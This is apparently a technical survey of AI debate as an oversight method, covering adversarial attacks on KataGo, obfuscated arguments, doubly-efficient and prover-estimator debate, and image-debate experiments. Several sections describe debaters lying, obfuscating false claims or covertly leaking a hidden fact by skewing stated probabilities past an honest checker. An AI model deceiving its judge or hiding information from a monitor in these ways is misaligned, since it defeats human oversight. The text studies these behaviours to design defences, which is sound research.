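The game tree grows much faster than the compute that self-play needs for near-perfect play. Going from an 8 by 8 to a 9 by 9 board multiplies the number of orders in which stones can fill the board by more than 10^31, but the compute by only seven. That growth is still exponential, though. If compute kept increasing sevenfold with each added row and column, near-perfect play on a 19 by 19 board would take about 280 million times as much as on a 9 by 9 board, but this is a long extrapolation from seven board sizes.

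Below the level of perfect play, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points on every board. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The slip-rate model predicts the same win rate in a long game if doubling the compute halves the slip rate. The gap between random and perfect play widened by 500 Elo points with each increase in board size, so larger boards left more room for differences in skill.

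*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), by Neumann and Gros, extended this work to Connect Four and Pentago, which has shorter games than Connect Four but many more options per move. Ratings grew with the logarithm of compute in those games too, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). This pattern helps developers predict how much stronger a model will become, but they can use it to measure the model's distance from perfect play only if a perfect player sets the top of the rating scale, as in Hex.

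Even a model that matches a perfect player may have weaknesses, because their games test it only in the positions those two players reach. Jones also notes that Elo ratings assume transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Go programs far stronger than any human have violated this assumption. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

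The adversary was trained with less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, but it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect. The adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary. Human experts also learned to use its strategy against KataGo without a computer's help.

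The results of these games are not close to the minimax value. If two players play each colour equally often, a perfect player loses at most half the games on average, whoever the opponent is. Wang and colleagues define a player's exploitability as how far above half the best possible opponent can raise that player's losses. An adversary's success puts a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is small, because a better adversary might succeed.

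*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The win rates below are for defended programs that made 65,536 visits (steps of tree search) per move, while KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from known attacks (May 2024 version) | 56% |
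| Nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries | 42% |
| Replacing the network with a vision transformer, a different design | 78% |

The defences did stop attacks the programs had seen before. After the nine rounds, the defended program could beat all the earlier adversaries. Its final attacker needed 26 per cent as much compute as the defence. Another new adversary used less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Extra search therefore helped much more against some attacks than others. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring strategy.

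Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only meets opponents with the same habits may never have to learn to handle a ring. Slips are random in the slip-rate model, but KataGo's are predictable, so an opponent can lead it to positions where it slips nearly every time, even if it rarely slips in ordinary games.

Low exploitability would make a single game reliable. If each debater would lose a won position at most 1 per cent of the time against any opponent, the result of a game between them is right at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the depth or branching factor. A low error rate against one familiar opponent does not guarantee this. Strength in self-play shows that a program has improved relative to its past versions and similar players, but the program could still be far from optimal play. If two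 debaters have the same blind spot, they may both miss a flaw that decides the question.

### Behaviour close to optimal play

Irving and colleagues ask separately whether practical training can get close to optimal play and whether debaters who are close to it tell the truth. They think adding randomness to their theoretical model could help define and analyse near-optimal play. The slip-rate model is a simple example of this approach, but it covers only who wins. Whether the debaters are honest also depends on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much credit the judge gives for a better argument and how much for exposing flaws in the opponent's.

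A losing debater has a reason to mislead even if it plays optimally. Every move in a lost position has the same minimax value, so a deceptive move is as good as an honest one, and it may be better against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which usually makes the final score worse but increases the chance of a win. They warn that a losing debater could lie for the same reason.

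Training could also move debaters away from honest play after they have reached it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of past opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but not always. In the nine rounds of Go training, for example, the program learned to beat every earlier adversary but still lost to new ones.

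Irving and colleagues also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal computations from earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though the debater who discovers one must still refute it in front of the judge. In 2018 they knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play, but its success in games such as Go gave them hope. The later attacks on KataGo weaken this hope by showing that self-play can produce a superhuman player that is still far from optimal.

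## Debaters with limited computation

Better training can reduce a debater's mistakes, but some of the winning moves guaranteed by the PSPACE theorem may take too long for any practical system to find. In the halving debate about a program that runs for 2^100 steps, Bob may have to run the program himself to find out which half of Alice's account is false. Running it would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

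The honest debater can end up doing most of the computation. Alice can quickly invent a false halfway state, but Bob needs the true one to refute her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could spend polynomial time on an argument that takes an honest opponent exponential time to refute.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the obfuscated arguments problem, one debater, Alice, splits a false claim into parts so that both debaters know one part must be false, but neither can tell which. Barnes and Christiano named the problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people.

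*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate over whether a number is prime to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. If it were, then by Fermat's little theorem 2^90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors. Alice can still claim that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Bob can try all eight numbers, find that 7 divides 91, and dispute Alice's claim about the second range.

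If 91 is replaced with the product of two random 300-digit primes, a computer can still show almost at once that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty. About 1,000 halvings reduce Alice's claim to a single possible factor, which the judge can check with one division. The judge makes no mistakes and the debate reaches its end, but Bob almost always loses because he doesn't know which half to dispute.

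If Alice splits the claim into b parts at each of k levels and only one of the final parts is false, an honest Bob who guesses reaches the false part with probability b^−k. With ten parts and three levels, he succeeds in one debate in 1,000. With two parts and 1,000 levels, his chance is about one in 10^300. A larger tree makes his task harder because each level multiplies the number of places where the flaw could be. It also weakens training, since even with the three-level tree, Alice would win about 999 debates, on average, for each one in which Bob caught the lie.

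In this example, the judge could run the primality test and ignore the debate. That doesn't help when Bob's doubts come from long experience with similar questions, which he can't set out step by step. The judge also can't reject every argument that Bob distrusts but can't find a flaw in, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about a long, correct argument, and the judge would see much the same exchange.

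Bob is usually better off in a board game. The rules determine every possible continuation, so he can search for a refutation, and even a short search often helps. In chess, a bad move may lose a piece within a few turns. But trying a billion possible factors of a 600-digit number tells Bob almost nothing about where the real ones are. Some positions in generalised games may also need exponentially long searches, but a player who is losing at Go has to find moves that are hard to answer, while Alice can obfuscate the claim about primes just by cutting a range into pieces.

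### Provers with small strategies

Complexity theorists studied players with limited strategies long before AI debate. In the 1990s, Condon and Ladner analysed proof systems in which a single prover tries to convince a judge who can toss coins. They required the prover's strategy, which specifies its reply to everything the judge might ask, to have polynomial size. These systems decide exactly the problems in MA, a version of NP in which the judge may toss coins and err up to a third of the time.

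If a prover's replies to every possible question are few enough to write out in full, extra rounds add nothing, because the prover can send them all at the start and the judge can then play both parts. The same argument applies to a prover that is a short, fast program, since it can send its code. Either prover can therefore convince a randomized polynomial-time judge only of answers to problems in MA, a class within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Without the limit on strategies, a single prover can convince the same judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

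### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited time. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

The subject of the debate is a procedure of T steps, some of which may call for human judgement. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions include finding the relevant studies, leaving out those with clear flaws and analysing the rest. Alice and Bob predict what people would say about each study, and only the judge asks anyone. The simplest version has three stages:

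1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob carries it out too. He names a step that he says is wrong and the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads those results and checks the step, asking a person if it calls for human judgement.

This works like the cross-examination of a circuit, except that Bob can find any wrong step in polynomial time by doing the computation himself, so the honest side always wins. Each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The number of questions people must answer does not grow with T, and the judge's time grows only with log T and the length of one question.

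Alice can't obfuscate by claiming that a number has no factor in some range, because that claim covers far more than one step. She would have to write out a check of every number in the range, which for the 600-digit example means up to 10^300 divisions.

The debaters can also find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the procedure, as in the proof of the PSPACE theorem. If the procedure has a million steps, Bob has enough computation to run them all himself, so he always knows which half to dispute.

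Alice may begin by proposing a solution, such as a research plan with reasons for each part. The method therefore extends to problems in NP and MA, where checking a solution may involve human judgement. The time limit covers defending the solution but not finding it.

#### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also provide a version of their protocol that treats human answers as random. Whenever a step needs a human answer, Alice states the probability that people would say yes. The debaters then draw an answer with that probability, using a random number they generate together so that neither can control the result. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability, and the judge then checks it by asking many people.

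Suppose Alice says that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in one of the caffeine studies. If Bob objects, Alice wins the debate when the share who see it is close enough to 75 per cent, and loses otherwise. If he never objects, the last step of the procedure decides the debate. The side with the right answer wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and taking the majority result of repeated debates is more reliable.

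The number of human answers needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the procedure is to those answers, and doesn't depend directly on T. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to settle one dispute, because the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600. A tighter proof might lower this number. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the method saves nothing over asking people about every step.

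Doubly-efficient debate covers computations that people could check by reading a full record of polynomial length. An AI system might answer some questions quickly with shortcuts learned from data, even though an argument in steps that people could judge would be far too long to write. Irving and colleagues hoped debaters could explore such an argument without writing it all out, but doubly-efficient debate gives up that possibility.

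The model also treats whatever people would answer as correct, so a mistake that people make consistently becomes part of the procedure. It is an open problem whether the guarantees can still hold when the answers to some questions are wrong.

### What a winning debater can reveal

A debater can win with a correct answer and still use the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater could select true evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, even though the judge did not ask about the cause.

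In the version of doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, Alice may want to convey one hidden fact, such as whether poor maintenance caused some damage. She adds a small amount, Δ, to every probability she states if the fact is true, and subtracts Δ if it is false. Bob is honest and checks each probability against his own samples.

If K = 1 and Δ is below 1/2,400, Alice's chance of winning is within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure itself gives a yes. The information she conveys is at least proportional to Δ²T until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about the hidden fact. Reaching that share takes about six million steps at the largest Δ this theorem allows. The result assumes that every step has a probability between 1 and 99 per cent and that the hidden fact is uncertain at the start.

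Limits on computation do not prevent this behaviour, because Alice only adds a number to an estimate she has to make anyway. A longer debate gives her more opportunities to do so. Larger distortions convey more but are easier for Bob to catch.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over many rounds. A check covering 256 rounds is enough to detect a steady distortion of 1/2,400. When the right answer is yes, an honest Alice still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while an Alice with a detectable distortion wins at most one debate in 150. The check gives the judge more work and protects only against this way of passing on information.

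### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to recover the advantage of splitting a claim without writing out the whole argument. They first circulated their method, prover-estimator debate, in 2025. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of a stable argument. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and no longer has to find the false part.

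1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the parts.
4. A consistency check compares what these probabilities imply about the whole claim with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains if that figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
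5. Alice picks one part, and the debate continues from step 2 with that part as the claim.
6. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities in the check.

Suppose Bob gives a 90 per cent probability to a claim that is true only if both its parts are, and then gives each part 60 per cent. Both parts can be true at most 60 per cent of the time, so his first figure was too high, and Alice gains if she said it was.

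This helps Bob against an obfuscated argument. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, he can call the whole claim false and give each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice then has to pick a part where he is wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where his figure is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his error there is at most one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains little. If Bob had to choose the false part himself, she would win 999 out of 1,000 three-level debates.

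#### What the theorem guarantees

For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average payoff close to or below what her share of correct answers would earn. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the truth. This construction is impractical because it requires the true answers, so training would have to find a suitable Bob another way.

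The bound on Bob's size also includes a factor of 2^(3b), where b is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The theorem therefore suits trees with few branches at each level.

An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward only if she can answer every part and her argument is stable. The number ρ measures how easily errors in the parts change the answer to the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the whole claim changes with probability at most ρε. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level so that a truthful Alice can make up for earlier losses once Bob's errors are exposed.

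Suppose a claim about a drug depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. In a mathematical proof where all b steps must be correct, a single error invalidates the proof, so ρ is b.

An honest Alice can therefore lose even if she knows the right answer and can answer every part, because her only efficient argument may be unstable. The protocol can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated false one and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims as proofs for a computer to check and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

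Prover-estimator debate also loses the exchange of arguments and counterarguments, since Bob replies only with probabilities. Its guarantee applies to the average over a set of questions, so the result of any one debate can still be wrong. Training must let Bob adapt to whatever strategy Alice settles on.

### Choosing parts by their effect on the answer

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of stable arguments with a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim into parts and answers yes or no to each. Bob calculates ρ from her answers and how the parts combine. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob draws a part at random, with a higher chance for parts that matter more to the answer, and the debate continues with that part. After k levels, a person judges the part that remains.

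Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a modelling assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If most of them don't, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one wrong answer is enough to make her claim false, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 50. The table gives his guaranteed chance of catching a false claim when every level has the same structure.

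| How the claim depends on its 99 parts | ρ | Chance over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |
| A majority must be true, and Alice says 50 are | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| A majority must be true, and Alice says 66 are | About 4 | About 1 in 64 |

In general, Bob's chance of catching an error is at least ρ^−k, compared with b^−k for a blind guess at a single flaw. An honest Alice never loses if she can split the claim within the limit on ρ and answer every part correctly. The debaters can therefore repeat the debate, and the judge can reject Alice's answer the first time Bob catches an error. If Bob's chance is one in 64 per debate, about 190 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95 per cent of the time.

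Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument but, unlike in the original theorem, he doesn't have to know which parts are false. The new guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable, according to the paper.

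The protocol is also close to the best possible. When ρ is the same at every level and each final part calls for a separate human judgement, any protocol that is right at least 95 per cent of the time must ask people at least 0.9 × ρ^k questions. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. The proof assumes that the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. A protocol might do better if it could use a complete description of how people reach their judgements, but the paper treats this as implausible.

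These results assume that the human judgement at the end of a debate is always right. If the judge had an independent 1 per cent chance of error in each debate, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85 per cent of the time, so it would be a mistake to reject her answer after one loss. The judge could count her losses instead, but would need many more debates to distinguish an honest Alice, who would lose 1 per cent of them, from a dishonest one, who might lose only about 2.5 per cent.

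### How the protocols change the tree

| Protocol | Depth | Branching | What limited debaters can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Polynomially many moves | Two or more options per move | No general guarantee, although unlimited debaters can settle all of PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient, full record | Two moves | Bob chooses among T steps | Procedures that people could check step by step |
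| Doubly-efficient, halving | About log2 T rounds | Bob chooses between two halves | The same procedures |
| Doubly-efficient, random human answers | Up to T rounds | Bob accepts or disputes each probability | The same procedures, if K is small enough |
| Prover-estimator | k levels | Alice chooses among a few parts | Claims with stable arguments whose parts Alice can answer |
| *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | k levels, repeated about ρ^k times or more | A weighted random draw among b parts | The same claims as prover-estimator debate |

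Doubly-efficient debate can make the game tree very shallow by giving Bob a single choice among many options. He can choose well because Alice has written out every step and he has enough computation to check them all. The length of that record limits which questions they can settle.

The last two protocols let the debaters explore an argument without writing it all out, but they can't go very deep. If ρ is 4, ten levels require about a million debates. This approach doesn't help with halving when both halves must be correct, because ρ is then 2, the same as the number of parts. The debate about the number of primes below 2^100 would still need about 10^30 repetitions.

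Random draws also make a single line of play weaker evidence. In the original tree, a perfect Bob always picks the branch that refutes a false claim, so a win for Alice proves that she is right. If Bob has only a one in 64 chance of finding the flaw, a judge who thought her claim 50 per cent likely to be true before the debate should raise that figure to only 50.4 per cent after she wins.

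## Image debates with near-perfect players and a weak judge

A program can play a small enough game almost perfectly by searching it, without any training. Two experiments have used this to stage debates between strong players in front of a weak judge. The players have access to a whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, must identify what it shows from only a few parts of it. Irving and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment in 2018, describe the setup as replacing a debater who "thinks better" than the judge with one who "knows more".

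### The 2018 digit game

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing one pixel, always from the strokes of the digit, until the judge has seen four or six. The judge then gives each of the ten digits a score, and the player whose digit scores higher wins. Neither player can lie about a pixel, but the player arguing for the false digit can pick misleading ones.

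The researchers trained the judge beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, then kept it fixed. The players used Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 rollouts per move. In each rollout, the search followed one line of play to the end and looked up the judge's scores for it. The players could consult the judge itself about the image being debated, so they did not have to generalise from training examples.

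With no players, the judge named the right digit 48.2 per cent of the time from four random pixels and 59.4 per cent from six. The table shows how often the honest player won, with and without precommitment by the liar.

| Pixels shown | Who moves first | Lie fixed in advance | Lie left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Average | 85.2% | 59.7% |
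| 6 | Honest player | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Average | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The players were strong but not perfect. If a digit has 100 stroke pixels, there are about 94 million possible sequences for revealing four of them and about 860 billion for revealing six. Ten thousand rollouts cover few of these sequences at the first move, although they are enough to try every pixel at the last. To model precommitment, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted a win for the liar if any lie worked, which gave the liar nine chances to benefit from a search error. Averaging three runs for each lie reduced that advantage and raised the honest player's result by 1.4 percentage points with four pixels and 1.2 with six.

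The lies that still worked exploited particular weaknesses in the judge. Its mistakes on random pixels involved many different digits, but successful lies mostly involved 8 and 9. The judge was especially likely to mistake a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only stroke pixels. Without that rule, an honest player could refute a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

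### Fixing the lie in advance

Without precommitment, the judge compares all ten digits at the end, and the liar wins if the judge ranks any wrong digit first. The lie can therefore depend on which pixels the honest player has revealed. Suppose the true digit is a 4 and the honest player, who has the last move, can reveal pixel P or pixel Q.

| Last pixel | Judge's ranking, highest first | Liar committed to 9 | Liar committed to 7 | Lie left open |
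|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 4, 7 | Liar wins | Honest player wins | Liar wins |
| Q | 7, 4, 9 | Honest player wins | Liar wins | Liar wins |

The honest player can beat a liar committed to 9 by revealing pixel Q, and a liar committed to 7 by revealing pixel P. If the liar has not committed to a digit, the honest player loses by revealing either pixel.

Precommitment moves the liar's choice among nine lies from the end of the game tree to the beginning. The honest player then needs a winning strategy against each lie, but it can be a different strategy each time. Without precommitment, the honest player needs a single strategy that defeats all nine. The order of moves matters in the same way in the Formula Game, where Alice could win because she set her last variable after seeing Bob's move.

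The order of play also mattered more when the lie was open. Irving and colleagues argue that the second player has an advantage whether the lie is open or fixed, because that player can copy any winning strategy of the first by ignoring the first player's latest move. With four pixels, moving second raised the honest player's win rate by 17 percentage points when the lie was open, but by only 3 when it was fixed. With an open lie, a liar who moves last only needs a pixel that puts any one of the nine wrong digits ahead.

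Accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent partly because the judge's task became easier. On random pixels, the judge had to rank the true digit above all nine others. After precommitment, it had to rank the true digit above only one other, which it would do more often even if the pixels were random. When the liar does not precommit, the judge still compares all ten digits, and the players raised accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six.

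The honest player won more often in the six-pixel game than in the four-pixel game, by 3.7 percentage points with precommitment and 14.7 without it. The six-pixel game was deeper, but the judge also saw six pixels instead of four, and two extra random pixels raised its accuracy by 11.2 points even without a debate. Irving and colleagues also trained a separate judge for each game length. We therefore can't tell from their results whether more moves help when the amount of evidence stays the same.

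### The same evidence in two turns or four

A follow-up study in 2026 compared debate with consultancy while keeping the amount of evidence constant. It divided each picture into 36 cells and always showed the judge four of them. The pictures came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each set, with simple statistical differences between the classes removed.

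| Protocol | Moves | Possible choices of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Alice names a class and picks all four cells | 58,905 |
| Two-turn debate | Alice names a class and picks two cells, then Bob picks two | 353,430 |
| Four-turn debate | Alice names a class, then she and Bob alternate, one cell at a time | 1,413,720 |

Alice names whichever class will do best with the judge, even if it is not the correct one. The study mainly measures how often the class she names is correct, because a trained system would later answer without a debate. It also measures how often the judge's own top choice is correct.

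When a helper picked the four cells that best supported the answer of a classifier with access to the whole picture, the judge came within 2.3 points of the classifier's accuracy on every image set. With random cells, the judge was 24 to 42 points behind.

### A fixed judge and players of varying strength

In one part of the study, the judge had trained only on random cells and stayed fixed. The researchers could solve this game exactly for all 10,000 test images, so they compared perfect players with deliberately weaker ones called quantilisers, which pick at random from the best few options instead of always picking the best. If four moves are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 to a player, one who picks from the top two gets 0.8 on average, and one who picks from all four gets 0.55. The researchers passed these averages up the game tree instead of the usual maximum and minimum. Only the choice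 of cells was random, and Alice always named the class with the best expected result.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to AI systems that maximise a score, since the highest scores may come from exploiting flaws in how people defined the score. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, a system that picks from the top tenth of a trusted range of actions has at most ten times the expected harm of one that picks from the whole range, because it can't make any action more than ten times as likely. This protection weakens over several moves, because picking from the top tenth twice can make a particular pair of moves 100 times as likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting optimisation in this way is worthwhile, because it restricts all of a system's planning.

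In the image game, weaker consultants gave better answers. A consultant who picks cells completely at random names the class that the judge gives the highest average probability over all 58,905 sets of four cells, so the answer draws on the whole picture. The table compares this consultant's accuracy with the results of perfect play.

| Image set | Judge, one random set | Average over all sets | Perfect consultancy | Perfect two-turn debate | Perfect four-turn debate |
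|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% |

When play went from random to perfect, the judge's accuracy under consultancy fell on all six sets, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. A perfect consultant looks for the class and cells that make the judge most confident, and often finds one of the judge's fixed errors. With perfect play, accuracy under debate was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the average over all sets. Bob picks half the cells, so Alice can't steer the judge to the rare combinations that make a wrong class look right. *Training Language Models to Win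 Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found a partly similar pattern in language models. Judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, but the paper found no such relationship for consultants.

With equally strong players, at whatever strength worked best, debate still beat the simple average by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. *my personal research agenda version 1*, a post that describes the same 36-cell game, reports about 95 per cent for debate on MNIST and 90 per cent for consultancy, and presents this as validating the basic setup. That earlier result is less impressive given that averaging the judge over random cells gives 93.5 per cent with no opponent.

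Under consultancy, the judge's accuracy rose as Alice became better at finding informative cells, then fell on five of the six sets as she began to exploit the judge's errors. It peaked when Alice was 78 to 95 per cent of the way to perfect play. A stronger Bob made Alice's answers slightly more truthful, but he also made the judge less accurate by picking cells that made her class harder to recognise.

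With perfect players, using four turns instead of two changed the accuracy of Alice's answers by at most 0.3 points, though it raised the judge's accuracy by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Alternating single cells can only help Alice defend the class she has named. She can still aim for the same two cells as in the two-turn game, and if Bob reveals one of them first, she no longer has to. But this helps her whether her class is true or false, so the extra turns need not give her more incentive to be honest.

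### Judges trained on the debates

The fixed judge had learned from random cells, but the players chose cells to win, so the researchers trained new judges on the games themselves. At each step, the players found their best play against the current judge, and the judge then learned from the picture's true class.

This procedure requires knowing the right answers, so it could not be used to supervise a system on questions that nobody can answer. Irving and colleagues had warned that, for the same reason, training the judge and players together would be a particularly bad test of debate. The 2026 study used the procedure only to find out whether debate helps a judge who has learned how the players choose their evidence.

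Solving the whole tree after every update would have taken too long, so the players searched a random sample. Each protocol had 1,296 evaluations per picture. The researchers also varied what Bob had to do. The table shows how often Alice named the true class when the judge knew which class she had named.

| Bob's task | MNIST, two turns | MNIST, four turns | Whitened FashionMNIST, two turns | Whitened FashionMNIST, four turns |
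|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only oppose Alice's class | 93.4% | 88.9% | 75.4% | 65.5% |
| Name a class before the cells | 94.0% | 88.3% | 76.2% | 67.5% |
| Name a class after the cells | 94.1% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 66.8% |

No form of debate clearly beat consultancy, which scored 94.4 per cent on MNIST and 75.5 per cent on whitened FashionMNIST. Debate's largest lead in these tests was 0.8 points. In a smaller test on CIFAR10, two-turn debate led by about one point, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

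The trained judges had mostly learned to accept Alice's answer. She could not exploit this freely, because each false claim that a judge could have caught trained it to trust her less. She could still do better by naming a false class when four cells were not enough to expose it.

When Bob has to commit to a class in advance and Alice's class is strong enough to beat any rival, he does best by naming the same class. Both players then score zero whatever they reveal, so neither has a reason to show useful cells. The 2018 rules avoided this problem by giving the players different digits. When the judge could not see which classes the players had named, the problem lowered its accuracy on MNIST to about 58 per cent, slightly below its accuracy on random cells. Letting Bob name his class at the end restored accuracy to 88 per cent with two turns. This gives Bob the same freedom the liar had in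 2018 when it did not have to commit to a lie, but it did not noticeably lower accuracy when the judge knew the players' classes.

The judge's task also affected accuracy. When judges only had to say whether Alice's class was correct, their training error fell steadily, but Alice's accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent, the level of guessing, with ten of the 13 judges. The researchers recommend that judges give a probability for every possible answer, though they do not know how to do this for open-ended questions.

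### Why four turns did worse

Two turns beat four in nearly every comparison with trained judges, by 4 to 10 points in the table above. The researchers found no clear explanation. One possible cause is how they divided the 1,296 evaluations. Each player considered 36 pairs of cells in the two-turn game (36 × 36) and six single cells per turn in the four-turn game (6 × 6 × 6 × 6), so the depth doubled while the branching factor fell from 36 to 6. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers report these numbers but do not connect them with the result.

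Searching six cells at a time is weaker than searching 36 pairs. Suppose each cell's value to a player is an independent, normally distributed random number, and a pair's value is the sum of its two cells' values. The best of 36 random pairs is then worth about 3.0 standard deviations of a single cell's value more than an average pair, while picking the best of six cells twice gains about 2.5.

Other results fit this explanation. With perfect players and a fixed judge, four turns did about as well as two. On whitened FashionMNIST, a trained judge's accuracy under consultancy rose from 73.5 to 76.6 per cent when the consultant searched 1,296 sets of cells instead of 324. Four-turn games also did worse than two-turn games when the judge could not tell which player had revealed which cell. This suggests that the players chose less useful cells, and makes it less likely that the judge had trouble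 following the extra turns.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the judge in the games with perfect players was also trained differently. But the result is poor evidence that depth itself does harm, since the players considered fewer options at each turn as the game became deeper.

### The opponent as a brake

The researchers conclude that debate with the fixed judge mostly limited exploitation of the judge. Under the complexity argument, debate should do more than this, because Bob's replies should let the judge settle questions it could not settle from Alice's evidence alone. That advantage should remain after the judge has learned to expect hostile evidence, but with trained judges, consultancy did about as well as debate.

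There is good evidence that debate limits the accuracy lost under consultancy. Its lead over perfect consultancy was largest on the two image sets where consultancy had lost the most accuracy. The evidence that debate has no further benefit is weaker, because the trained judges faced only players that used a small sampled search. The judges were also small networks, and the researchers accept that larger ones might make better use of debate on more complex pictures.

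They also point out that random cells from these pictures usually favour the true class, which is why the average over all sets does so well. Random lines from a book would rarely help answer a specific question about it. For such a question, averaging a judge's verdicts over random evidence might be little better than guessing, which would leave debate more room to improve on it.

The image games also limit the judge's evidence, whereas the PSPACE theorem concerns a judge with limited computation. A judge with unlimited computation could work out every possible argument about the four cells by itself. The researchers therefore suggest that debaters' arguments may help most when the judge has the evidence but lacks the computation to interpret it.

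In a test of a minimal kind of argument, the players could attach a one-bit signal to each cell they revealed. On whitened FashionMNIST, this widened the tree they searched from 256 lines to 4,096 without adding turns. The signals changed debate accuracy by less than 0.6 points on both that dataset and CIFAR10. They mostly repeated the class Alice had named, which the judge already knew.

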